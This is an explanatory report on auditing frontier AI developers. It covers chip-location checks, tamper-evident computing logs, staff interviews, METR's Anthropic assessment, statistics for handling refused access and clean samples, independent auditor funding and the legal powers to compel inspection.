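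In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to turn left, open the third rack and hold up a code that the auditor has just read out. These requests make it harder to pass off a recording or AI-generated video as live. The camera should sign its footage cryptographically, with the time and location. The auditor can also have the employee switch on a machine and run the attestation check on camera.

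In a return request, inspectors pick serial numbers at random from a register of chips and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an inspection point, such as an American embassy. They check the chips and send them back. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more should cause little disruption, and the government could lend spares. A late or missing chip would lead to further investigation or a visit.

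A few requests are enough to expose diversion on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case. If half of a buyer's chips are missing, five random requests have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs about 300 requests for a similar chance, and visiting the site is probably cheaper.

Forty-eight hours is long enough to fly a chip in from a neighbouring country, so Avellar and Grunewald want owners to use an established courier. The inspector should also check where the courier collected the parcel. A private auditor could use a hired laboratory instead of an embassy.

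Timing a chip's responses remotely is a way to check its location without travelling to the site or shipping anything. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers at known locations. A rudimentary version has worked on H100 chips. But someone could take control of one of the servers, or use unusually fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is.

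All these methods test whether a chip is where its owner claims. That catches a smuggler who pretends to still have chips that are gone. An AI developer hiding a training run is more likely to have chips it hasn't declared, or to misreport what its chips are doing. The register could match the racks even if the developer were breaking its promise on those machines, so the auditor also needs reliable records of the work the chips do.

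### Committing to computing logs

The advance declarations described in "Deciding when to arrive and how much warning to give" can cover computation in fine detail:

1. The developer records what each chip did in each hour, including the model it ran, the data that went in and the result.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of each record, gives the auditor the fingerprints and keeps the records.
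3. Weeks later, the auditor draws some fingerprints at random and asks for the matching records.
4. The auditor recalculates the fingerprints to confirm that nobody has changed the records.
5. A separate computer repeats the recorded work and compares the results.

The invented developer would produce about 3.5 billion such records a year, but it doesn't have to send a fingerprint for each one. It can combine the fingerprints in pairs, combine the resulting codes in pairs, and continue until one code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The auditor keeps the final code, and the developer can later prove that a particular record was in the set by supplying about 32 other codes from the tree.

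If the developer used false records to hide a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the auditor would have to repeat only about 1,500 randomly chosen chip-hours out of the year's 3.5 billion to have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run.

Repeating one chip's hour of work is difficult in practice because, during a large training run, the chip constantly exchanges data with others, and the repeat requires knowing what it received. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, proposes putting simple devices called network taps on the data centre's cables. The taps fingerprint the traffic and pass only the fingerprints to the inspecting side, while the operator stores either the traffic itself or the information needed to reproduce it.

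When the inspectors choose a record, the operator loads the data into an isolated computer system at the site. This system evaluates the work and releases only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the model was on an approved list, so confidential data never leaves the building. The draft proposes running the evaluation on several independently built computers so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

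Two correct runs can give slightly different results because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The auditor has to allow for small differences, and a developer might try to hide changes within that margin. Larger mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as a faulty chip or a bug. According to the draft, a cheat could dismiss any anomaly as a malfunction, but treating every bug as a violation would soon destroy an agreement. Both sides therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate in advance and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

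The auditor should count a missing record as a failed check unless the developer can show what happened to it. If the contract instead excused the loss of 1% of records, a developer could leave out every record of a run that used 0.2% of the chip-hours and stay within the allowance.

When a record passes, the auditor knows that it has not changed since the developer committed to it and that the work described gives the stated result, but not which chip did the work. The developer could have used the listed chip for a secret run and done the declared work on another chip. If declared work fills nearly all the time of every chip on the register, that other chip must be missing from the register. Re-running records is therefore most useful alongside a full count of chips.

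The complete system does not exist yet. The draft is at version 0.2 and was posted partly so that specialists could find mistakes. The system is meant to be installed within weeks or months, using existing components, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. The design assumes constant monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. SciCheck's successful tests of random re-running used far smaller models than frontier developers train.

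A simpler version is possible now. Each evening, the developer can use ordinary software to fingerprint its job logs, evaluation results and safety decisions, then send the auditor the resulting codes. The developer could still record something false on the day, but the auditor would notice if it wrote a missing safety review in June and dated it March.

### Interviewing staff

Some decisions leave no record, but the people who made them may remember them, so the auditor should interview staff as well as read files. The auditor should choose the interviewees from the payroll and contractors' invoices, and include people who left in the past year. If the company proposes the interviewees, it will probably offer people who are good at presenting its policies.

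The auditor needs to interview two groups. People involved in the sampled decisions can explain what happened, and people drawn at random from the selected teams may know about things that nobody logged.

Auditors should interview staff without managers present. Suppose 5% of staff know about a hidden practice, and each of them has a 50% chance of mentioning it in private but only a 10% chance in front of a manager. With 40 randomly chosen interviewees, the auditor has a 64% chance of hearing about it in private interviews and an 18% chance if managers are present. This assumes that people decide independently whether to speak, which is too optimistic if management has told them all what to say.

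Interviewing more people than necessary also makes it harder for management to work out who revealed something. Staff need legal protection as well, which "Who controls the sample, who pays the auditor and who can compel entry" discusses.

The auditor should ask about particular events before showing anyone the log. For example, the auditor might ask two engineers separately who approved the March release, what tests had finished by then and whether anyone objected. If the log shows an approval on Tuesday but both engineers remember customers using the model on Monday, the auditor can check the change history. People forget dates, so one discrepancy proves little, but the auditor should seek an explanation if the same discrepancy appears in several releases.

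As with chips, the comparison should run in both directions, so the auditor also looks in the log for events that staff mention.

A survey can reach more people, but those who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR drew partly on informal Slack polls. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Enthusiastic users may have been more likely to respond, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Drawing names from the staff list and following up with those who don't reply would address the bias in who responds, but it wouldn't make people better at judging their productivity.

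### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest existing case of an outside group working with a frontier developer's internal records is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

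METR saw measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, test scores for internal models, forecasts for future models and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. This list comes from METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The models included three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October. Anthropic gave METR different codenames for them from the ones it used internally. An auditor would also need the internal names to trace such a model through the job logs.

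METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Someone who had read only the public report would have been less likely to realise how close the company was to the threshold.

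METR's experience also shows how incomplete records can mislead. METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow further progress and found no significant ones for the next 12 months. But its understanding of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and it remained unsure of its conclusion. If the assessment had ended a few weeks earlier, METR might have reported something different.

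Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material included analysis of the bottlenecks.

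Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he argued the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. The redactions did not limit what METR saw, but they made the public rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

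Anthropic invited METR, and McCandlish describes the material as data that Anthropic gave METR access to. Neither his account nor METR's summary mentions a random draw of documents or interviewees, or explains who picked the individual items. This matters more for the documents and interviews than for the test scores, provided METR had the scores for every model.

METR needed to talk to the staff responsible for the data, and a random draw might have missed them. A future assessment could add a second group, chosen at random from the staff list. If 5% of staff knew about a practice, a random group of 15 would have a 54% chance of including at least one of them.

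By mid-October 2026, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic had also given METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). A reviewer who can search these systems may be able to draw a sample without asking anyone to prepare it. But companies often restrict their most sensitive projects to a few people, so a reviewer with an ordinary employee's permissions could still miss them.

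## Dealing with refused access and stating the result

A random sample supports a conclusion about the whole company only if the auditor gets to inspect everything selected. A developer may refuse entry to a site, keep inspectors waiting or offer a different site. If it does this only where it has something to hide, the sites that remain are no longer a random sample.

### Refusals and replacements

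Suppose three of the invented developer's 40 sites are defective and the auditor draws 27. The draw has a 97% chance of including at least one of the three. But if the developer refuses entry to every defective site drawn, and the auditor leaves refusals out of the results, the chance of detecting a defective site falls to zero, as it would if the developer had picked the sites.

Choosing replacement sites at random doesn't stop a developer from hiding defects by refusing access. If the auditor visits another site after each refusal, the developer can refuse every defective replacement too, until the auditor has made 27 clean visits. The developer stops gaining from refusals only when the auditor counts each one against it.

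Financial auditors already have rules for items they cannot examine. Under the British edition of the international standard on audit sampling, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the auditor tests a replacement if the test does not apply to the selected item, such as a cancelled cheque in a test of payment approvals. If the test does apply but the auditor can carry out neither it nor a suitable alternative, perhaps because the company has lost the documents, the item counts as a failure. The American equivalent, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, ordinarily treats such items the same way in tests of a company's controls. Under that standard, auditors should also consider why they could not examine an item and, in tests of amounts, what the reason implies about fraud and management's integrity.

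An audit contract with an AI developer could turn this into four rules:

- The developer never chooses a substitute. Replacements come from the spare list that the original draw produced, in order.
- A spare replaces a site only if the check does not apply there, for instance because the site closed before the audit date.
- Each check has a time limit for access, and a longer delay counts as a refusal even if the inspectors get in later.
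- The auditor logs every refusal, with the time and the reason given, and reports all of them.

Developers sometimes have a good reason to refuse access, such as a gas leak. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions only when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they want a fair process for settling disputes. Although a good reason may clear the developer of bad faith, the auditor still hasn't seen the site and has to keep it in the results as uninspected.

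The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a contract can limit how long a dispute over access lasts. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, one country can request a "challenge inspection" of another that it suspects of a violation. The inspected country must give access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry. If the two sides can't agree on the boundary of the site, the inspected country's proposal takes effect after 72 hours, but it must include the whole area named in the request. Meanwhile, the inspectors photograph and log vehicles leaving the site.

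These limits are much too long for an AI audit, since a developer can stop a job in seconds. The treaty also exempts people and private cars from inspection as they leave the site. That exemption matters more for a model's weights, which fit on a pocket-sized drive, than for tonnes of chemicals. An AI contract should set limits in minutes for running jobs and in hours for racks, and require software to record every deletion and large data transfer during a delay.

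### Managed access

Managed access falls between full access and refusal. Inspectors work within agreed limits that protect the inspected party's secrets. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country the right to protect sensitive sites but also requires it to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. Part IX of the convention's Verification Annex also makes managed access available in routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants, which the OPCW selects using scores and a random draw.

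AI developers have real secrets to protect. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on discussions with 39 experts to identify seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the work is over. According to the report, which Google supported, developers restrict access because of such risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

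Whether a limit damages the audit depends on whether it hides the thing the auditor came to check. The annex lists several permitted limits, and most have a close equivalent at an AI developer:

| Limit in the chemical treaty | Equivalent at an AI developer | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers, covering displays | Covering a whiteboard of research ideas during a chip count | None |
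| Testing samples only for listed chemicals | Software that answers only whether a run exceeded the limit | None, if the auditor can trust the software |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas | One auditor reads the unredacted file | Conclusion stands, but rests on one person's judgement |
| Letting inspectors choose a set number of buildings | Letting the auditor choose 5 of 20 server halls | Conclusion stands, but is weaker |
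| Logging off computers | Stopping all jobs before the auditor enters | Chip count unaffected; no conclusion about running jobs |

The auditor has to choose the halls for the same reason it has to choose the sites. Even then, restricted access can greatly reduce the chance of detecting a violation. Suppose two of the 40 sites each have a violation in a single hall, and the auditor visits 27 sites. With full access, the chance of detecting at least one violation is 90%. If each site has 20 halls and the auditor may enter only five per site, the chance falls to 31%.

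When a country gives less than full access, the annex requires it to make every reasonable effort to address the concern in another way. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. This duty is weaker than it sounds, because "reasonable" is open to dispute and the country decides whether to lift the cover. An AI audit contract can be stricter by naming in advance the alternative for each limit on access. For example, a developer that won't show a job's code might have to repeat part of the job on a separate computer and show that the result matches its records. If the developer offers no alternative that tests the claim, the auditor should record a refusal.

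Developers can often protect their secrets by controlling where auditors work rather than what they see. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site work, monitored laptops, and "clean teams", whose members may read confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

### Three refusals among 27 sites

Suppose the auditor draws 27 of the 40 sites, inspects 24, finds no failures and is refused access to the other three. The failure rate in the sample is 0% if those three all comply with the rules, and 3/27, or 11%, if none of them does. In general, with *f* failures and *r* refusals among *n* units drawn, the rate lies between *f*/*n* and (*f* + *r*)/*n*.

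The consequences for all 40 sites depend on how many of the three are defective:

| Defective sites among the three refusals | Failure rate in the sample | Best estimate for all 40 | Upper limit for all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 7% | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 11% | 4.4 | 8 |

The upper limit is the largest number of defective sites that would still produce a result this good more than 5% of the time. The auditor doesn't know which row is true, so it can rule out only the possibility that nine or more sites are defective.

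Leaving out the three refusals and reporting 24 clean visits gives an upper limit of three, but only by assuming that the refusals had nothing to do with the condition of the sites. Visiting three spares and finding them all clean would lower the worst-case limit only from eight to seven, because the three refusals would still be unexplained. Getting into the refused sites and finding them clean would lower it to two.

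Statisticians have long used such worst-case bounds for surveys that some people don't answer. *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) traces the idea to a 1954 review of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour. Its example is an American survey that sought to follow 6,812 young people. Of those who reported their employment status in 1991, 78% had a job, but 18% of the sample gave no answer, so the true rate could be anywhere from 64% to 82%. Sampling error added only about one percentage point at each end. A larger survey with the same share of missing answers would have had almost the same range.

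The usual objection to worst-case bounds, that they are too pessimistic, has less force in an audit than in a survey. People skip surveys for all sorts of reasons, so it is hard to believe that everyone who skipped an employment survey was out of work. But a developer may know which sites are defective and has a motive to refuse access to exactly those.

### Reading a clean sample

Even if nobody refuses access, a sample with no violations does not prove that there are none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for the same problem. If none of *n* patients had a complication, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. This "rule of three" approximates the rate *p* at which *n* patients in a row would have no complication only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n*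 = 0.05. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and the upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

The rule works for long lists such as the developer's 400,000 chips. If an auditor checks 300 random chips against the register and finds them all, up to 1% of the chips could still be missing. That is 4,000 chips, enough to carry out a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under 90 days.

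For a short list, the rule gives a limit that is too high, because each visit leaves fewer sites unchecked. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) provides software for exact limits. The idea is to consider every possible number of defective sites and discard those that would make the observed result too unlikely. Suppose an auditor visits 27 of 40 sites and finds no defects. Two defective sites would both be missed 10% of the time, so two remains possible. Three would all be missed only 2.9% of the time, so the auditor can rule out three or more at the 95% level.

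| Clean visits among 40 sites | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 12 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 27 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 36 | 1 | 3.3 |

To rule out even one defective site, the auditor would need 38 clean visits.

These limits apply to simple random samples. If the auditor had visited the four largest sites and drawn 23 of the other 36, it would calculate the limit for the 36 separately. With no failures, that limit is also two, and the auditor would know that any failing site was not one of the four largest. This design therefore gives a better result for the same number of visits.

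The limits also assume that inspectors recognise every defect they encounter. Financial auditors call the danger of missing one "nonsampling risk". If inspectors recognise only 60% of defective sites, the upper limit after 27 clean visits rises from two defective sites to five.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that an upper limit chosen out of caution can mislead when someone uses it as an estimate in a further calculation. Suppose a regulator oversees ten developers with 400,000 chips each and makes 300 clean checks at each one. The limit for each developer is 1%, or 4,000 chips, and adding the ten limits suggests that 40,000 chips could be missing. But the 3,000 clean checks pooled give a limit of 0.1%, or 4,000 chips in total. For decisions that need a best guess, Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the sample with prior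 knowledge and stating that knowledge openly.

### When the sample contains failures

When a random sample contains failures, its failure rate is the best estimate of the rate for the whole list, and *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) derives margins of error for that estimate. If an auditor draws 80 of the developer's 500 training runs and finds that eight broke a rule, the estimate is that 50 of the 500 did. The 95% interval is roughly 25 to 90 runs, so reporting only the 50 would greatly overstate the estimate's precision.

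An estimate below the acceptable rate is not enough to pass a company. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and tests 60 items. With no failures, the auditor may accept the result. With two failures, the estimate is only 3.3%, but the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is too high. The example doesn't cover a single failure, but even one is too many under the 5–10% risk that the standard suggests as a possible benchmark. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one failure 19% of the time.

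The auditor can then enlarge the sample, but it has to count the original items too. If it discarded a bad sample, drew 60 new items and accepted the company when those were clean, a company with a 5% failure rate would have a 9% chance of passing instead of 4.6%. A better plan is to test 33 more items after a single failure and accept the company only if all 33 are clean. The auditor should write this plan down before the first draw. The chance of wrongly passing a company with a 5% failure rate is about 7% under this plan.

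If the failures have something in common, such as a location or a period, it may be more useful to test every item that shares that feature, as the FRC's standard allows. For example, if all eight rule-breaking runs came from one team, the auditor could examine all of that team's runs. The results from these extra runs, like those from any visit added during an audit, should stay out of the estimate for the company.

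Companies often describe a failure as a one-off. The FRC's standard lets auditors accept this only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work has made them highly certain that the failure is not typical of the rest.

A single violation can disprove some claims, even if it is a true one-off. If a developer says it has carried out no training run above an agreed limit, one confirmed run above the limit proves the claim false. The auditor should first rule out a logging error. It can then stop sampling, because it doesn't need to estimate how common violations are. It may still look for further violations to decide what the developer must fix.

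Financial auditing standards are otherwise less demanding than an AI audit should be. Both standards let auditors rely on professional judgement instead of statistics and accept "haphazard" selection, in which a person picks items without a system. That may be adequate for invoices, where the auditor can combine the sample with many other tests. But nobody can calculate an inclusion probability for a haphazard choice, so an AI auditor who selected sites that way could not state an upper limit.

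### How long a result lasts

Conclusions about a past period stay valid, but conclusions about the present go out of date. If an auditor estimates how many release decisions skipped a review in 2026, no later event will change the true number, although someone may discover decisions missing from the list. But if a developer replaces 5% of its model versions every week, only about half of the versions on the auditor's list will still be in use after 13 weeks, and the versions that replaced the rest had no chance of being selected.

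Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor a model's behaviour continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and become invalid when one of them changed. They acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count.

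For the invented developer, a reasonable schedule might be:

| Subject of the conclusion | Expires after | Earlier events that require a new draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and sites | 3 months | A new site; a delivery or transfer of more than 750 chips |
| Teams' safety practice | 6 months | A reorganisation; a serious incident; a credible report from staff |
| Model versions in use | 2 weeks | A new version; a change to the safeguards |

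The developer should have to report these events, but the auditor also needs the right to order a new draw on its own initiative. The schedule should apply only to clean results. Otherwise, a developer with a bad result could open a small site and declare the finding out of date. A failure should stand until an auditor confirms that the developer fixed it.

### Wording the conclusion

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, as well as anything the auditor could not examine and why. The chemical weapons inspectors' report must also assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. For a sampled audit, the conclusion needs some numbers too. The auditor of the 40 sites might write:

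> We checked whether the developer's sites contain any racks of AI chips that are missing from its asset register. The conclusion covers every site where the developer's computing ran on 2 November 2026. We listed 40 sites and compared the list with leases, electricity bills and cloud payments, but it may omit halls that another company rents on the developer's behalf. We drew 27 sites at random, with an equal chance for each, and gave all of them two hours' notice on the same morning. We inspected 24 and found no unregistered racks. The developer refused access to the other three, citing a landlord's objection at two and giving no reason at the third. If none of the three refused sites has unregistered racks, we can say with 95% confidence that at most two of the 40 sites do. If all three have them, the limit is eight. Both limits hold only if our inspectors recognised every unregistered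 rack at the sites they entered. This conclusion expires on 2 February 2027, or earlier if the developer opens a site or moves more than 750 chips.

A press release about the same audit might read:

> Independent auditors inspected 24 of our data centres without advance warning of which sites they would choose. Every site they inspected passed.

Both sentences are true, but most readers would conclude that the company has no unregistered racks. The release leaves out the three refusals, the possible gap in the list and the number of sites that could still be defective. Changing it to "auditors are 95% confident that we comply" would make it false, because even the favourable reading allows for two defective sites.

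Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer publish a summary of the full report along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An auditor should withhold that statement from any summary that omits the refusals or the upper limit. Neither reveals a trade secret, so the developer would have no good reason to redact them.

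## Who controls the sample, who pays the auditor and who can compel entry

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that a manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Even without a bribe, an auditor can be friendly if the audited company chose it, pays it and can replace it next year. The developer may also refuse to let the auditor in, and a private contract gives the auditor little help then.

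### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally each factory hires and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system.

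Under the old system, an audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

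- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool, raised for the study, paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

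Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
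| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The reduction therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

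About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. This estimate is somewhat fragile, since it drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found the plant at more than ten times the limit. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but gave most other plants very little incentive.

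### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the improvement can be attributed only to the package as a whole.

Under the new system, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, provided nothing else changed at the same time. The evidence that re-checks helped is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate at plants still under the old system, apparently because they realised that engineers might re-check those plants too.

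No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or of the central pool. Duflo and colleagues make a sensible economic argument that the parts depend on one another, but the experiment did not test it. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still sell a favourable report. Re-checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

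The study also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Assigning an auditor does not ensure that the audit takes place, since about 30% of plants under each system submitted no audit in the first year, despite a possible penalty of closure.

### A common fund for AI audits

AI developers still choose their own assessors. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. METR worked unpaid, but it too was invited by Anthropic and could not publish what Anthropic redacted.

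Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

In a version of the Gujarat system, each developer could pay a set fee into a fund run by an outside body. That body would assign an accredited auditor by lot and hire a second team to repeat 20% of the checks. If an audit at the second assurance level costs around $1 million, six developers would pay about $6 million a year, plus perhaps $1.2 million for the re-checks.

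A second team that repeats a random 20% of findings has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten falsified findings, but only a 20% chance of repeating a single falsified one. Random re-checks are therefore better at deterring habitual leniency than at deterring the falsification of one important finding, so the second team should always repeat the few findings on which the overall conclusion depends.

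An environmental auditor needs about a day per visit, while an AI auditor may take weeks to understand a developer's job logs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work. A fixed three-year term would suit AI audits, as long as the developer could not end it early. If a training job has finished, the second team can't measure it again ten days later, so that team should work from log copies that the first team sealed on arrival.

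There are also few qualified AI auditors, and some already have contracts with developers they might draw in the lottery. The body running the lottery would have to exclude those pairings, which could leave a developer with only one or two possible auditors, so it could easily guess which one was coming.

### American inspectors in China

Even a well-paid auditor needs control over what it examines. The PCAOB, the American board that inspects audit firms, lacked that control in mainland China and Hong Kong until 2022, although firms there audited hundreds of companies listed on American exchanges.

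China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records* explains that Chinese law barred companies from giving the board information that might be sensitive for national security. The US and Chinese governments negotiated for years. Thomson Reuters' *House Democrat Presses Chinese Ambassador on PCAOB Audit Inspection Deal* reports that they disagreed about redactions, who would choose the audits, and access to staff and working papers. An AI developer and its auditor could easily disagree about the same three things.

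The deadlock ended after Congress made refusal expensive. A law of 2020 threatened to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if China blocked inspection of its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. A fact sheet from PCAOB (2022) sets out the board's conditions for what it called complete access:

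- The board alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete audit papers and can keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from everyone who worked on the audits.

The board then tested whether China would keep to the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and chose audits of the kinds China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. It began with five audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. It added two more after the firms gave further details of their work, and another because of something one firm disclosed on the first day. The right to add to a sample after arriving is worth copying in AI audits, provided the auditor reports the additions separately from any random draw.

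Chinese authorities supplied all the papers without redactions and arranged every interview the PCAOB requested. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In each of the seven, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB described such high deficiency rates as "not unexpected" in places it inspects for the first time.

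The board had picked difficult and previously forbidden cases, so seven out of eight is a poor estimate of how common bad audits were. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the client's accounts were false. But investors had been relying on these firms for years, and American inspectors had been unable to find the problems.

The agreement lets the board choose what to inspect and see full records, but the inspections were not a surprise. The firms learned they had been selected after the two sides signed on 26 August, and fieldwork began in September. Firms with advance warning can alter even the files of a finished audit. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined KPMG's American firm $50 million, partly because staff had used leaked PCAOB inspection lists to revise audit papers before the inspectors came. Former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired were involved in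 the leak. Their involvement is a strong argument for the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit firms.

The arrangement with China was still in force in late 2026, though American politicians doubted how well it worked. In February, Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that the SEC's chair wanted new board members to look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The chair told senators that the new members would evaluate whether there was "robust access by competent auditors" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). Two Republican lawmakers have argued that the deal leaves investors exposed because Chinese law treats important business information as state secrets (House Select Committee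 on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB*).

But inspections continued, and by October they were taking place in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the board's chairman spent four days in China that month and watched some of the work. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes continued full access as the key to further cooperation. If China obstructs inspections, the board can reverse its finding at any time, which would restart the countdown to a trading ban.

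### What the law allows

An AI auditor would benefit from similar backing, but few laws provide it. Europe has the strongest powers, but the most useful ones cover only part of what a developer does.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

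These powers let an outsider decide what to test, but they do not include a right to enter a data centre. A request must state its purpose and set a deadline, so the developer always has notice. A research model that never leaves the company's American offices may also fall outside the rules.

The Act has separate rules for AI products built on such models, which give regulators the same powers as Europe's product-safety inspectors, who can enter business premises unannounced. The Commission's AI Office has these powers when the same company made both the model and the product. It could use them to inspect a developer's chatbot, but it is much less clear that they would cover an undeclared training run with no associated product.

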